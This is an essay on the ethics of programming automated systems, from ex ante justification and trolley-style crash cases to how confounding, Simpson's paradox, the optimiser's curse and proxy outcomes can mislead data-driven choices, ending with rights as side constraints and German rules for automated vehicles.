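If Steuwer is right, a designer can't always treat unknown victims as people who each face a small risk. When a car's sensors reliably fail to recognise one model of wheelchair, the people who use it are already vulnerable, even if the designer doesn't know who they are. They are more like the Californian with the genetic predisposition than someone whose fate depends on a roulette wheel.

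### Programming time and run time

Scanlon originally rejected the ex ante view because it seemed to permit a rule under which doctors pick a few people at random for painful and dangerous experiments. Before the draw, such a rule might be in everybody's interest, since each person is likely to gain from the medical knowledge and unlikely to be chosen. Scanlon has since moved towards the ex ante view, partly because of Frick's work. Frick proposes the decomposition test as a way to keep the ex ante view without accepting the experiments.

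The test applies to procedures with several stages, each involving a voluntary action by a person or by a machine acting in a person's place. It permits such a procedure only if the action at every stage is justifiable to each person at the time it happens. Frick contrasts two ways of treating 100 children with paraplegia. The test permits giving them all a risky pill that kills ten and cures 90, because giving the pill is the only action and every child's prospects are good at that moment. It rules out an automatic process that picks ten children by lottery, kills them in experiments and uses the results to cure the rest. Once the lottery is over, ten particular children face death so that others can walk, and nobody can justify that to them.

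The six-person crash also has two stages. The designer chooses the policy, and later the car detects five people in one place and one in another, and steers. Frick holds that equal chances at the first stage are not enough. Steering into the one person must also be justifiable to that person when the car does it, so the argument from acceptance in advance can't settle the question by itself.

Francis and Karhu oppose this use of the test in *Getting machines to do your dirty work* (2023). They argue that it can be permissible to program a machine to do what a human would not be permitted to do in the same situation. A present-day machine has no moral duties, so in their view its behaviour at run time is neither justified nor unjustified. Only human actions need justification, and the relevant action is the programming, which takes place when the programmer knows less about the situation.

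Their main example is a medical robot with three unconscious patients, Ali, Bianca and Annabelle, who have different blood types. The patients' disease will soon develop into one of three equally likely forms, the same one in all three patients. Each form spares the patient with one blood type and kills the other two. The robot must give a drug to all three or to none. The drug kills the patient who would have survived without it and cures the other two.

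Before the form of the disease is clear, the drug reduces each patient's risk of death from 2/3 to 1/3. Once it is clear, giving the drug means knowingly killing a particular patient who would have lived, and Francis and Karhu expect most people to think this wrong. They conclude that a programmer may irrevocably instruct the robot, before the form is clear, to give the drug later, although a doctor at the bedside with full information should not give it.

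The strongest argument against them is Marc Fleurbaey and Alex Voorhoeve's principle that if you know you would rank two options the same way whatever the missing facts turned out to be, you should rank them that way now. The programmer knows that giving the drug will seem wrong whichever patient it would kill, and so should not order it. Francis and Karhu note that Harsanyi's theorem implies, with a few minor assumptions, that only utilitarians can consistently accept both this principle and the rule that we should do whatever is in everybody's interest beforehand.

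Francis and Karhu give up the full-information principle. They first point out that it would condemn ordinary behaviour. Most people would prevent one death rather than any number of headaches. Delivering millions of aspirins by lorry is almost certain to kill somebody, yet hardly anyone wants to stop the deliveries.

They then imagine three separate drugs, one for each patient. Giving Ali his drug while the form of the disease is unknown cuts his risk of death from 2/3 to 1/3 and affects nobody else, much like a dangerous operation for a more dangerous cancer. The same is true of Bianca's drug and Annabelle's. If giving each drug is permissible whether or not the other patients have had theirs, then giving all three should be permissible too, and that has exactly the same effects as giving the single drug. A critic can answer that the three decisions together, unlike any one alone, make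 it certain that the drugs will kill exactly one patient. But the critic must then explain why this certainty justifies denying Ali a treatment that halves his risk.

Francis and Karhu also deny that the decomposition test explains what is wrong with the automatic experiment. In their variant, a doctor presses a button that kills ten children at random, and researchers then study the bodies. None of the children had objected to their bodies being studied. The procedure passes the test because the victims are chosen and killed in one stage and the later research harms nobody, but it still seems as bad as the original. They infer that the wrong lies in killing children to use their bodies, regardless of when anyone learns who the victims are.

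They claim only that being in everyone's interest beforehand gives a policy some justification, and they mention cases in which that may not be enough. A town's residents might all have a better chance of survival if its ambulances were programmed to run over a pedestrian whenever stopping would lead to more deaths among the patients on board. The residents might also gain from a machine that kills healthy people at random for their organs. Most people reject both policies, so lowering everyone's risk can't be the only condition a programmer has to meet.

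If it was right to program the medical robot to give the drug, but a doctor who later sees that the drug will kill Bianca ought to stop it, then the programmer has given an order that somebody should override. Francis and Karhu prefer to answer this practical difficulty by limiting their claim to machines that nobody can override between the programming and the act. They also consider whether a fair procedure gives people a reason to respect its result, as a lottery does after the draw. An automated car in the last second before a crash probably meets the no-override condition because no human could intervene in time, but a system that ranks patients for organs does not, because hospital staff can read the names on the list before anybody operates.

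## How recorded outcomes can mislead the choice

The arguments for maximising start from known probabilities. In Thoma's rescue centre, the chance of success at the second accident is given as 50 or 34 per cent. A real designer has to estimate such chances, usually from records of what happened when people took the same actions in the past. Someone who fully accepts maximising can still choose the wrong action, because the action with the best record is not always the one that would do best if the system chose it.

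### Kidney stones

*Comparison of treatment of renal calculi* (Charig, Webb and colleagues, 1986) compared ways of removing kidney stones in 1,052 patients. A treatment counted as a success if the stones were gone or were smaller than 2 millimetres after three months. Open surgery, in which the surgeon exposes the kidney, succeeded in 273 of 350 patients (78 per cent). Keyhole surgery, in which the surgeon removes the stone through a small cut in the skin, succeeded in 289 of 350 (83 per cent). It also cost the National Health Service about half as much, £1,861 against £3,500.

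A machine that ranked the two operations by overall success rate would choose keyhole surgery for everybody. But *Counterfactual Reasoning and Learning Systems* (Bottou, Peters and colleagues, 2012) uses counts from the same study to show that the ranking reverses when patients are split by the size of their stones.

| | Small stones | Large stones | All patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open surgery | 81/87 (93%) | 192/263 (73%) | 273/350 (78%) |
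| Keyhole surgery | 234/270 (87%) | 55/80 (69%) | 289/350 (83%) |

Open surgery did better for both small and large stones, but worse overall. Statisticians call this kind of reversal Simpson's paradox, after a 1951 paper by Edward Simpson.

The reversal happened because doctors gave the two operations to different patients. Open surgery is the harsher operation, so they mostly kept it for large stones, which are harder to treat. Three-quarters of the open-surgery patients had large stones, compared with fewer than a quarter of the keyhole patients. Each overall rate is an average of the rates for small and large stones, weighted by the share of patients with each. For open surgery the average is 0.25 × 93 + 0.75 × 73 = 78, close to its rate for large stones. For keyhole surgery it is 0.77 × 87 + 0.23 × 69 = 83, close to its rate for small stones.

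The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Simpson's Paradox* (2021) gives a more recent example. Early in the Covid-19 pandemic, a larger share of known cases died in Italy than in China, even though the share was larger in China within every age group. Full reversals are probably uncommon. The entry cites simulations that put their probability at no more than about 3 per cent, but gives reason to doubt that the simulations' assumptions fit real data, which researchers can split in many ways. An uneven mix of patients can also mislead without a reversal, by making a small advantage look large or hiding it.

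### Which figure should guide the choice

A maximiser wants to know what would happen if the hospital gave everybody the same operation. To answer that, both operations have to face the same mix of stones. Of the 700 patients, 51 per cent had small stones and 49 per cent had large ones. Applying each operation's success rates to that mix gives:

- open surgery: 0.51 × 0.931 + 0.49 × 0.730 = 0.83
- keyhole surgery: 0.51 × 0.867 + 0.49 × 0.688 = 0.78

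The two overall figures have almost exactly changed places. The general formula is

P(success | do(a)) = Σ_z P(success | a, z) · P(z),

where z is the size of the stone. The expression do(a) means that somebody imposes action a on all patients, whatever their condition. Without the "do", the probability describes only the patients who happened to receive a. The formula gives the right answer if stone size is not itself a result of the treatment, and if no unrecorded factor influences both the choice of operation and its result. A factor that influences both is a confounder.

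The same counts could support the opposite choice. Suppose the two middle columns recorded the patient's blood pressure after the operation, low or high, and doctors had assigned the operations by tossing a coin. Success would be more common among patients with low pressure, and 77 per cent of the keyhole patients would have low pressure, against 25 per cent of the others. Keyhole surgery could then help partly by lowering blood pressure, and splitting the patients by blood pressure would hide that benefit. The right comparison would be between the overall success rates, 83 per cent against 78 per cent.

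A factor that lies between an action and its result in this way is a mediator. In the encyclopedia's example, contraceptive pills promote blood clots through a chemical in the blood, but they also prevent pregnancy, which itself causes clots. Comparing pregnant women only with pregnant women would therefore miss part of the pill's net effect. Statistical tests on these variables alone can't distinguish a confounder from a mediator, because either could have produced the same data. Distinguishing them requires knowing or assuming what causes what. That is easy for kidney stones, because the stone had its size before the doctor chose a treatment, but the order of events is much less clear for many columns in a hospital database.

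Adjusting for stone size may not be enough either. *Confounding*, a post on Léon Bottou's website, suggests that the surgeon's experience could also affect the results. If the most experienced surgeons did most of the open operations, their skill could account for some or all of the advantage, and the table wouldn't show this. Shock-wave treatment, which breaks up the stones from outside the body, raises a similar doubt. It was the cheapest option in the 1986 study and succeeded in 92 per cent of cases, but that overall rate doesn't show how difficult those patients' stones were.

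The choice also depends on how success is defined. On the figures above, open surgery for everybody would succeed in 83 per cent of cases. Using open surgery only for large stones, and keyhole surgery for small ones, would succeed in 80 per cent. The success rate excludes complications, which are more common with open surgery, and three extra percentage points may not justify them.

The 1986 figures are also not enough to decide how surgeons should operate now. *Percutaneous nephrolithotomy versus open surgery* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2019) pooled studies of staghorn stones, which are large and branched. Keyhole surgery cleared the stones less often than open surgery at first, but the final clearance rates did not differ significantly, and keyhole patients had fewer complications.

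Bottou and colleagues, who worked on the software that places advertisements on the Bing search engine's pages, found a reversal like the one in the kidney stone data. Overall, users clicked the second advertisement on a page more often when the software expected the top one to attract many clicks (7.5 against 6.2 per cent). When the researchers split the pages into two groups by the software's estimate for the second advertisement, users in both groups clicked it less often beneath a top advertisement that was expected to attract many clicks (4.8 against 5.1 per cent, and 15.6 against 18.1). The overall figures could therefore mislead someone into placing ordinary advertisements beneath popular ones. The researchers think the overall pattern most likely arises because people who want to buy something click more on everything. They add that a click model that allowed for this would probably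 be more accurate but could still lose the company money, because it would move some advertisements to positions where fewer people notice them.

### Three successes in three attempts

Even a fair comparison can mislead if it includes too few cases. Suppose one treatment has succeeded in 3 of 3 patients and another in 90 of 100. The first has the higher recorded rate, but a treatment that works only 70 per cent of the time would succeed in all three patients about a third of the time (0.7³ ≈ 0.34).

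One way to allow for this is to begin with a prior, a probability distribution that describes what the chooser believes about the success rate before seeing any results. A uniform prior treats every rate between 0 and 1 as equally likely. After s successes in n cases, the expected success rate is then

(s + 1) / (n + 2),

as if the chooser had seen one more success and one more failure than there were. The first treatment's estimate is 4/5 = 0.80 and the second's is 91/102 = 0.89, so a maximiser with one patient to treat should choose the second.

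On the same assumptions, there is still a 36 per cent chance that the first treatment is actually better. If a system will treat thousands of people, it might therefore be worth trying that treatment on a few more, though those few would accept a worse expected outcome for the sake of later patients.

Choosing a uniform prior is not always sensible. If similar treatments usually succeed 95 per cent of the time, the chooser could count that experience as 20 earlier patients, 19 of them treated successfully. The estimates become 22/23 = 0.96 and 109/120 = 0.91, and the first treatment ranks higher. The rarer the event, the more cases it takes for the data to outweigh the prior, so a driverless fleet must cover an enormous number of miles to establish its fatality rate.

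### The optimiser's curse

Even if the estimate for each option is right on average, the highest of many estimates will be too high on average, because an option is more likely to rank first when its value is overestimated. Smith and Winkler (2006) named this problem in *The Optimizer's Curse*.

In their simplest example, three options all have a true value of zero, and the estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate averages 0.85, so someone who picks that option expects 0.85 on average but gets zero. The average rises to 1.54 with ten such options and to about 2 with thirty, as *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* also reports. The last column below applies these figures to treatments that all work 70 per cent of the time, each tested on 100 patients.

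| Equally good options | Average error of the highest estimate (standard deviations) | Average recorded success of the apparent best |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 70% |
| 3 | 0.85 | 74% |
| 10 | 1.54 | 77% |
| 30 | 2.04 | 79% |

When the options are equally good, a chooser who picks the one with the best recorded result is disappointed by how it performs but is no worse off for the choice. The danger is greater if that result is then used for another purpose. Suppose a regulator approves any system that succeeds in at least 75 of 100 test cases. A system with a true success rate of 70 per cent would pass about one time in six, but a developer who tested ten versions with that same rate and submitted the best result would pass about five times in six.

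The error shrinks when the options differ in value, because the best one needs less luck to rank first. For two options whose estimates have a standard deviation of 1, the average disappointment is 0.56 × e^(−Δ²/4), where Δ is the true difference between them. This gives 0.56 when Δ is 0, 0.44 when Δ is 1 and 0.21 when Δ is 2. Smith and Winkler found this pattern by simulation. *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (2007) replaced some of their figures because of an error in the simulation, but the pattern remained.

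Their remedy is to pull each estimate towards the value that the chooser would have expected beforehand, and to pull harder on the noisier estimates. Statisticians call this shrinkage. The uniform prior had the same effect when it turned 3 out of 3 into 0.80. If the prior and the errors are both normally distributed, the adjusted estimate is

prior mean + [prior variance / (prior variance + error variance)] × (estimate − prior mean).

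Suppose that road-safety plans of a certain kind save 50 lives on average, with a standard deviation of 10. Analysts estimate that plan A would save 70 lives, with a standard error of 20, and that plan B would save 62, with a standard error of 5. Adjusting for these errors reduces A's advantage over the average plan to a fifth of its original size and B's to four-fifths, which gives estimates of 54 for A and 59.6 for B. A maximiser would choose A using the raw estimates but B using the adjusted ones. If the two estimates had been equally noisy, the adjustment would have lowered both without changing their order.

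The average is often unknown beforehand, so a hierarchical analysis estimates it from the whole set of options. *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on a Columbia University statistics blog, notes that its author and Smith and Winkler published overlapping papers on this approach a year apart. But shrinkage corrects only for chance. If keyhole surgery's record overstates its success because its patients had small stones, a larger sample makes the estimate more precise but doesn't remove the bias, and shrinkage then hardly changes it.

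### Asthma and pneumonia

In the 1990s, American researchers trained several models to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit patients at high risk and treat the others at home. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) reports that one of these models contained a rule that predicted a lower risk of death for patients with asthma.

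Pneumonia patients with asthma really did die less often than others in the data, because hospitals usually sent them straight to intensive care and the care worked so well. A hospital that used the rule to send them home would have taken away the treatment that kept their risk low. This problem is called confounding by treatment, because the recorded outcome reflects both how ill people were and what doctors did about it.

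The researchers decided against using their most accurate model, a neural network, because nobody could inspect it for other rules of this kind. Caruana and colleagues later returned to the data, which covered about 14,000 patients, roughly 11 per cent of whom had died. Their model showed the same misleading effect for asthma. However, it adds up a separate effect for each feature and for some pairs of features, so a doctor can see the effect of asthma and remove it. The model was about as accurate as the less transparent methods they compared it with.

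In *Interpretability, Then What?*, Wang, Kale and colleagues (2022) later described software for editing such models and reported that physicians had begun using it to correct models of pneumonia and sepsis risk.

Editing out a misleading number doesn't supply the right one. If nearly all the patients with asthma received intensive care, the records contain almost no evidence of how they fare without it. The kidney stone results could be adjusted for stone size only because some patients with each size of stone had each operation.

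### Cost as a stand-in for need

A system can also accurately predict the wrong thing. Many American health systems have used commercial software to find patients with complex needs for care-management programmes, which give them extra help. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examines one such product at a large academic hospital, using records for 6,079 Black patients and 43,539 white patients.

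The developer had trained the software to predict how much each patient's care would cost, which it did about equally well for Black and white patients. But among patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, the hospital spent about $1,800 a year less per Black patient than per white patient, partly because Black patients had less access to care. Black patients were therefore sicker than white patients with the same risk score. At the score above which the hospital automatically put patients forward for the programme, Black patients had 4.8 active chronic conditions on average, compared with 3.8 for white patients. The researchers calculated that removing this gap would raise the Black share of those put forward from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent.

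Cost was a proxy outcome, a recorded quantity used in place of one that is harder to measure. Black patients made up 14.1 per cent of the highest-risk group when the researchers trained a model to predict cost, and 26.7 per cent when they trained one to predict active chronic conditions. They then worked with the developer on a measure combining health and cost that reduced the bias by 84 per cent on their index.

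Even a better proxy for illness, such as recorded diagnoses, can mislead, because people who rarely see a doctor may have illnesses that nobody has recorded. Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel later showed in *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* (2024) that giving a model more information can make this problem worse. If police patrol one district more heavily, for example, a person's address may help to predict arrests while making the model worse at predicting crime.

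Even a perfect measure of need would not be enough for a maximising rule, because the sickest patients are not always the ones a programme helps most. The rule has to be based on the difference the programme would make to each person.

### Accurate predictions that harm patients

Checking whether a model's predictions come true can fail to catch such mistakes. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) shows why with a hypothetical example. A hospital has been giving radiotherapy to all its end-stage cancer patients and wants to spare some of them the side effects. It builds a model that predicts survival from how fast a tumour is growing, and continues the treatment only for patients with the best predicted survival, those with slow-growing tumours. But radiotherapy works better on fast-growing tumours, so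 the hospital has withdrawn it from the patients it was helping.

To see what happens to the model's accuracy, suppose that half the patients have slow tumours and half have fast ones. Suppose also that radiotherapy does nothing for patients with slow tumours but raises six-month survival from 20 to 40 per cent for those with fast ones.

| | Alive at six months: slow tumours | Fast tumours | All patients | AUC |
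|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everybody treated | 60% | 40% | 50% | 0.60 |
| Only slow tumours treated | 60% | 20% | 40% | 0.71 |

AUC is a common measure of how well a model tells people apart. Here it is the chance that the model gives a randomly chosen survivor a better score than a randomly chosen patient who died, counting ties as half. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing. The model now looks better by this measure, although ten more patients in every hundred die within six months.

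Conversely, a model that does good can appear to get worse. Suppose a clinic has treated nobody, and a model separates patients with a 40 per cent risk of a heart attack from an equally large group with a 10 per cent risk. The clinic treats the high-risk patients, and their risk falls to 15 per cent. The AUC then drops from 0.70 to 0.56, because the two groups now differ less in risk. A manager who watched only the AUC might withdraw a model that was preventing heart attacks.

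Hospitals also check whether a model is calibrated, meaning that among people with a predicted risk of, say, 40 per cent, 40 per cent go on to have the outcome. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that if a model is calibrated both before and after doctors begin to act on it, acting on it has made no difference to outcomes. The outcome rate among patients with the same predicted risk is then unchanged, so either the hospital did not switch their treatment or the switch had no effect on that rate.

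The proofs cover a simple setting, in which patients differ in one yes-or-no feature and the hospital previously treated either everybody or nobody. The researchers used no patient data, but in their simulations harmful policies with improved AUC appeared at ordinary treatment effect sizes, and the improvement could exceed 0.1. They also note that the American and European regulatory guidance they reviewed on monitoring medical AI focused on predictive performance, and that monitoring this would not reveal this kind of harm.

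### Trials and their limits

Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend testing the decision itself. In a cluster randomised trial, researchers randomly assign which doctors can use the model, then compare the outcomes of the two groups' patients. Random assignment breaks the link between treatment and every confounder, including those nobody has thought of. Comparing a hospital before and after it adopts a model is weaker, because other policies and general trends may change at the same time.

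But trials are slow and expensive. Bottou and colleagues note that testing a change to advertising software typically takes a couple of months and requires engineers to build the complete change first. Controlling for users and advertisers at once is also probably impossible, because several advertisers compete in every auction. A similar problem arises when automated cars share a road with the drivers in the comparison group. In medicine, *Confounding* raises the question of whether researchers may stop doctors from doing what they believe is best for a patient. A trial that kept asthma patients out of intensive care would be hard to defend.

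When a trial can't be run, researchers can estimate the effect of an action from existing records, as in the kidney-stone calculation. Van Amsterdam and colleagues suggest models that predict each patient's outcome with and without treatment, so that a maximiser can use the difference. But such models depend on causal assumptions that the records can't confirm, and when nearly all patients of one kind received the same treatment, the records contain almost no data on how those patients would fare under the alternative.

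### The cost of tracing consequences

Even with reliable causal estimates, a machine may be unable to work through all the options. *On the Computational Complexity of Ethics* (Stenseke, 2023) uses a salad bar to introduce the problem. An ingredient that tastes good alone may taste terrible with another, so finding the best salad means checking every combination. There are 2ⁿ − 1 combinations of n ingredients, or over a billion for 30 ingredients.

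An emergency service with 30 measures that it could take or leave faces the same number of combinations. Some measures interfere with each other, as when two of them need the same road, so it can't simply pick those that look best one at a time. A computer that checked a billion combinations a second would finish in about a second. With 50 measures it would need 13 days, and with 60 about 37 years. (The paper says 37 billion years for 60, apparently by a slip.)

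This count covers only the combinations and assumes that the value of each is already known. Stenseke finds further obstacles in estimating causes and in acting on partial information, and concludes that a perfect moral machine, one that must always find the best answer, is impossible. However, many practical problems have enough structure for a program to find a good answer quickly, though it may be unable to show how far that answer is from the best one.

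Card and Smith doubt that anyone could calculate the value of even one future state of the world, since people's welfare may depend on its fine details. They also point out that people respond to rules. If a legislature regulates lending, banks will look for profit within the letter of the law, so the legislature has to predict their reactions as well as the law's direct effects.

A fixed rule that forbids some actions shortens the search. If the emergency service rules out ten of its 30 measures in advance, the number of combinations falls from about a billion to about a million, and the machine never has to predict the effects of the forbidden measures.

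## Rights that limit what may be done for a better total

Even with accurate estimates and enough time to compare every option, a machine could find that the best total requires something most people think nobody may do. *The Trolley Problem* (Thomson, 1985) gives the best-known example. A surgeon whose transplants never fail has five dying patients who each need an organ. A healthy young man with the right blood type comes in for his yearly check-up, and killing him for his organs would save all five. The surgeon asks him, and he says no. Everyone Thomson asked about the case said the surgeon may not operate.

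Kamm (2024) notes that nonconsequentialists deny that it is always right to do whatever brings about the greater good, but can accept that consequences matter in some ways. They then have to explain why a surgeon may not kill one person to save several others.

### Side constraints and goals

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Robert Nozick called rights "moral side constraints upon what we may do". The Fraser Institute's *Theory of Rights* (2022) introduces his view that there are things no person or group may do to an individual. Nozick contrasted this view with treating rights as a goal, which would mean that people should do whatever leads to the fewest violations overall.

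A designer can build a goal of this kind into an objective function by adding a penalty. Suppose an agent must either kill one innocent person or let five others die. Each death subtracts 1 point, and each killing subtracts a further 10. Killing the one scores −11. The score for refusing depends on why the five would die and on whose killings the penalty covers.

| Why the five would die | Kill the one | Refuse, if everyone's killings count | Refuse, if only the agent's killings count |
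|---|---|---|---|
| Illness | −11 | −5 | −5 |
| A gang will murder them | −11 | −55 | −5 |
| The agent poisoned them earlier | −11 | −55 | −55 |

If the five are ill, the penalty stops the surgeon, as any penalty above 4 would. If a gang will murder the five unless the agent murders the one, the same penalty favours the agent's committing the murder, and a larger penalty favours it more strongly. The puzzle about side constraints is why anybody should refuse to commit one violation when refusing leads to five, if violating a right is so bad.

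Counting only the agent's own killings gives the expected answer about the gang, but it conflicts with Thomson's judgment in another case. Her surgeon once poisoned his five patients to inherit their money, and now repents. If they die, he will have killed five people, but if he cuts up the young man to save them, he will have killed only one. Thomson still thinks he plainly must not operate. To match her verdict, the penalty would have to cover only killings that the agent would commit by acting now, and she asks why the present tense should matter so much.

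Even with that penalty, killing would score higher than refusing if there were enough patients. With twelve, refusing would score −12 and killing −11. A side constraint removes killing from the list of options before any scoring, so the number of patients makes no difference.

### Why not commit one violation to prevent five?

Nozick's defence of such rights draws on Immanuel Kant's principle that people are ends and not merely means. He argues that no larger being exists for whom five people's gains make up for one person's loss. The person who dies loses the only life they have and gets nothing in return.

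Using somebody as a means is hard to define exactly. Thomson considers a simple test: an agent uses the one person only if the agent could not have saved the five if that person had not been there. The surgeon meets this condition because he needs the young man's organs. Someone who diverts a runaway trolley from five people onto a track with one person on it does not, since an empty track would have served just as well. Thomson then imagines that the side track loops back towards the five, so that only the one person's body stops the trolley from reaching them. The agent now needs that person, but Thomson can't believe that an extra bit of track makes a major moral difference.

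A second answer appeals to what makes a body belong to somebody. Woollard, in *The New Trolley Problem*, compares it with owning a laptop. A laptop isn't really mine if other people may use it whenever they like, or if I must type out strangers' work whenever that would help them more than it would burden me. Likewise, for my body to be mine, there must be a constraint against others harming it, and I must be permitted not to put it at their service. If anyone could kill me whenever doing so prevented two killings, my body would be at the disposal of whoever had the most lives to save. On this account, the five people the gang murders do suffer violations, but the gang commits them.

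Foot (1967), in *The Problem of Abortion and the Doctrine of the Double Effect*, raises a more practical worry. A murderer known to keep his promises could make it our duty to kill an innocent citizen by threatening to kill two people if we refused. A published rule for machines would make this easier. If cars always swerved to reduce the number of deaths, five people could step into the road together and force a car onto the pavement, where it might kill someone. A consequentialist can accept this point, however, because it concerns the bad effects of a predictable policy.

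Hooker (2020), in *The Role(s) of Rules in Consequentialist Ethics*, doubts that a violation is worse because you commit it yourself. In his view, a bad act of your own is no worse than two equally bad acts by other people. Defenders of side constraints can accept this and still hold, as Thomson does, that judging which acts are worse doesn't by itself settle which are permissible.

None of these answers shows that a constraint must hold whatever the stakes. *Side constraints, Lockean individual rights, and the moral basis of libertarianism* (2011), a chapter on Nozick, argues that he slides from "to some extent" to "entirely". Showing that rights limit the pursuit of good totals does not show that they always take priority over it.

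### The driver and the bystander

In Foot's most famous example, the driver of a runaway tram can only steer from one narrow track to another. Five men are working on one track and one man on the other, and the tram will kill anyone on the track it enters. Foot thinks the driver should steer towards the one man.

Her explanation is that people have a negative duty not to injure others and a positive duty to help them, and that the negative duty is generally stricter. The driver faces two negative duties, because he will injure somebody on either track, so he should do the least injury he can. A hospital with one large dose of a scarce drug, which could save either one patient who needs all of it or five who need a fifth each, is choosing between two ways of giving aid, so it too may save the greater number. But somebody who kills a man to use his body for other patients injures one person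 to help others, and saving more people doesn't justify that.

In Thomson's version of the case, the driver has fainted and a bystander sees a switch that would turn the trolley. A bystander who does nothing lets five people die but kills nobody, so on Foot's account the bystander should leave the switch alone. In 1985 Thomson thought that the bystander may turn the trolley, though perhaps need not, and concluded that the difference between killing and letting die can't by itself explain why the surgeon may not operate. She changed her mind about the bystander in a 2008 article, *Turning the Trolley*.

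A maker of automated cars has some features of both. Hübner and White (2018), in *Crash Algorithms for Autonomous Cars*, think the designer is arguably closer to the bystander. The designer is outside the car and would be intervening in a crash that threatens some people and not others. But unlike a bystander, who did not set the trolley going, the maker built the car and sent it onto the road. The maker also writes both the instruction to carry straight on and the instruction to swerve.

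### Does a programmed swerve do harm?

A car that swerves into somebody can naturally be said to do harm, but it is harder to say whether a car that hits somebody by continuing straight does harm or merely allows it.

Woollard imagines a car taking a dying passenger to hospital down a narrow road where a pedestrian is trapped ahead. If the car stops, the passenger will die from the delay, and if it continues, it will crush the pedestrian. Woollard thinks the car must stop, and that the simplest explanation is that continuing would do harm. This supports the comparison with Foot's driver. If a car would do harm both by carrying straight on into five people and by swerving into one, negative duties count against both options, and the car should hit the one.

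A driver who freezes while her car skids into a pedestrian counts as having done harm, even though she didn't move, because people treat the car as an extension of the person in control. But nobody controls a driverless car in quite that way. On the traditional view, the car is not a moral agent either, so a person it hits has no more complaint against it than a person struck by lightning has against the lightning. Woollard suspects that existing ideas don't settle when somebody counts as doing what the car does, and that societies may have to agree on conventions for this. She still insists that the conventions must include some constraint against running people over.

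The permission to let harm happen changes more. In an example from Geoff Keeling, a motorcyclist is skidding towards a crowd of pedestrians. A nearby automated car can brake and let the crowd die, or drive into the motorcyclist, killing him but saving the pedestrians. Keeling thinks requiring the car to intervene is too demanding. Woollard replies that if the car is empty, it is hard to see who the demand falls on. The car's body doesn't belong to it as a person's does, and the programmers have to specify some response either way. She leaves open the separate question of whether the car may kill the motorcyclist. If the car has passengers and could save the crowd only by putting itself in the way, the passengers have a claim against being put at risk inside a machine that is serving other people.

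The reason for a constraint affects whether it applies to machines. Suppose pushing a man off a bridge to stop a trolley is wrong only because of what it shows about the person who pushes him. A robot would lack the relevant attitude, so automating the killing might make it permissible. If the constraint comes from the man's claim not to be killed, it applies whether a person or a robot pushes him. Designers have reason to rely on the second reason, because people still have such claims when a machine acts on them.

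### Involved and uninvolved people

Hübner and White argue against Jan Gogoll and Julian Müller, who defend a rule of minimising harm on grounds of self-interest. If owners could choose their cars' crash settings, each would be safer with one that protected the car's occupants, whatever other owners chose, but everyone would be worse off if all owners chose it. Gogoll and Müller conclude that self-interested people would want one compulsory setting. They then argue that it should be the setting that minimises harm, because people with equal chances would accept it in advance.

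Hübner and White compare this with John Harris's survival lottery of 1975, which is much like Francis and Karhu's machine that kills healthy people at random for their organs. In the lottery, a computer would pick a person to kill whenever that person's organs could save two or more patients, so everyone would be more likely to receive an organ than to lose one. Anyone who rejects the lottery can't defend a crash rule solely on the grounds that it gives everyone equal chances and better prospects.

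They argue that the reasoning does not account for the fact that some people are uninvolved in the crash. A car should not plough into a roadside café to protect its occupants or those of other cars, even if fewer people would die. Gogoll and Müller say in a footnote that it is still unclear who counts as "affected", but their method provides no principled reason to exclude café customers, because anybody might turn out to be one.

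Hübner and White offer two ways to define "uninvolved" and don't choose between them. Under the first, uninvolved people are those who would be unaffected if the car took no action. They have a negative right not to be killed, while people already in danger have only a positive right to help. The second definition is based on people's claims and comes from a 1976 case of Thomson's. Five track workers have accepted a known danger for higher pay, while the mayor has invited a picnicker onto the other track and promised that it is safe. The picnicker has a stronger claim than the workers, at least against the mayor. Similarly, people are uninvolved in a crash if they could fairly expect to be safe where they were and had not chosen to enter traffic.

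The two definitions often disagree:

| Person | If the car took no action | By fair expectation |
|---|---|---|
| Motorcyclist in the next lane | Uninvolved | Involved |
| Café customer outside the car's path | Uninvolved | Uninvolved |
| Café customer in the path of a skidding car | Involved | Uninvolved |
| Passenger in a car heading for a wall | Involved | Involved |

A ban based on the first definition would stop cars from swerving into any occupied lane. It would also seem to forbid turning the trolley, since the man on the side track is safe until somebody throws the switch. Lawlor (2022), in *The Ethics of Automated Vehicles*, says the real problem for anyone who wants to bar cars from swerving is to explain why we may divert the trolley in an apparently similar case. The second definition fits the trolley case better, because all six track workers have the same claim. But people's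 expectations depend partly on the rules already in force. If the law let cars mount the pavement to save lives, pedestrians could no longer expect to be safe there, so we can't show that the law would be wrong by appealing to expectations alone.

Hübner and White would still minimise harm among people who are involved. They add that a car with fixed limits is easier for other drivers to predict than one that recalculates everything, and that its behaviour is easier to explain after a crash.

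### Rule 9 and German law

The German government's Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving set a similar limit in 2017. Rule 9 of its twenty rules covers unavoidable accidents. It forbids distinguishing between people by personal features such as age, gender, or physical or mental condition, and it forbids offsetting victims against one another. General programming to reduce the number of injuries may still be justifiable under the rule, but people who help create the risks of traffic must not sacrifice those who don't.

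The ban on offsetting seems to conflict with the permission to reduce injuries. The Commission's explanation resembles the argument from acceptance in advance. A program that lowers the risk to every road user equally is in the interest of everyone, including those it later harms, as long as nobody can identify those people in advance. The Commission admitted that its members had not fully agreed on this.

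In 2021 the German parliament amended the Road Traffic Act to allow vehicles without a human driver in approved areas. Such a vehicle must have an accident-avoidance system designed to prevent and reduce harm. If the system can't avoid damaging one legally protected interest or another, it must give human life the highest priority. If it can't avoid endangering one life or another, it may not weigh them by personal characteristics. These provisions adopt the first part of rule 9 but contain nothing on offsetting victims against one another or protecting uninvolved people, so it is unclear whether a car may steer towards one person to spare five.

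### Harm for which nobody answers

Rights also matter after a crash. When one person violates another's rights, the victim can usually demand compensation and sometimes punishment, whereas the victim of a landslide has only been unlucky. People killed by automated cars or weapons don't seem merely unlucky. But if violating a right means breaching a duty, and machines have no duties, then showing that these people's rights were violated requires identifying a human being who breached a duty.

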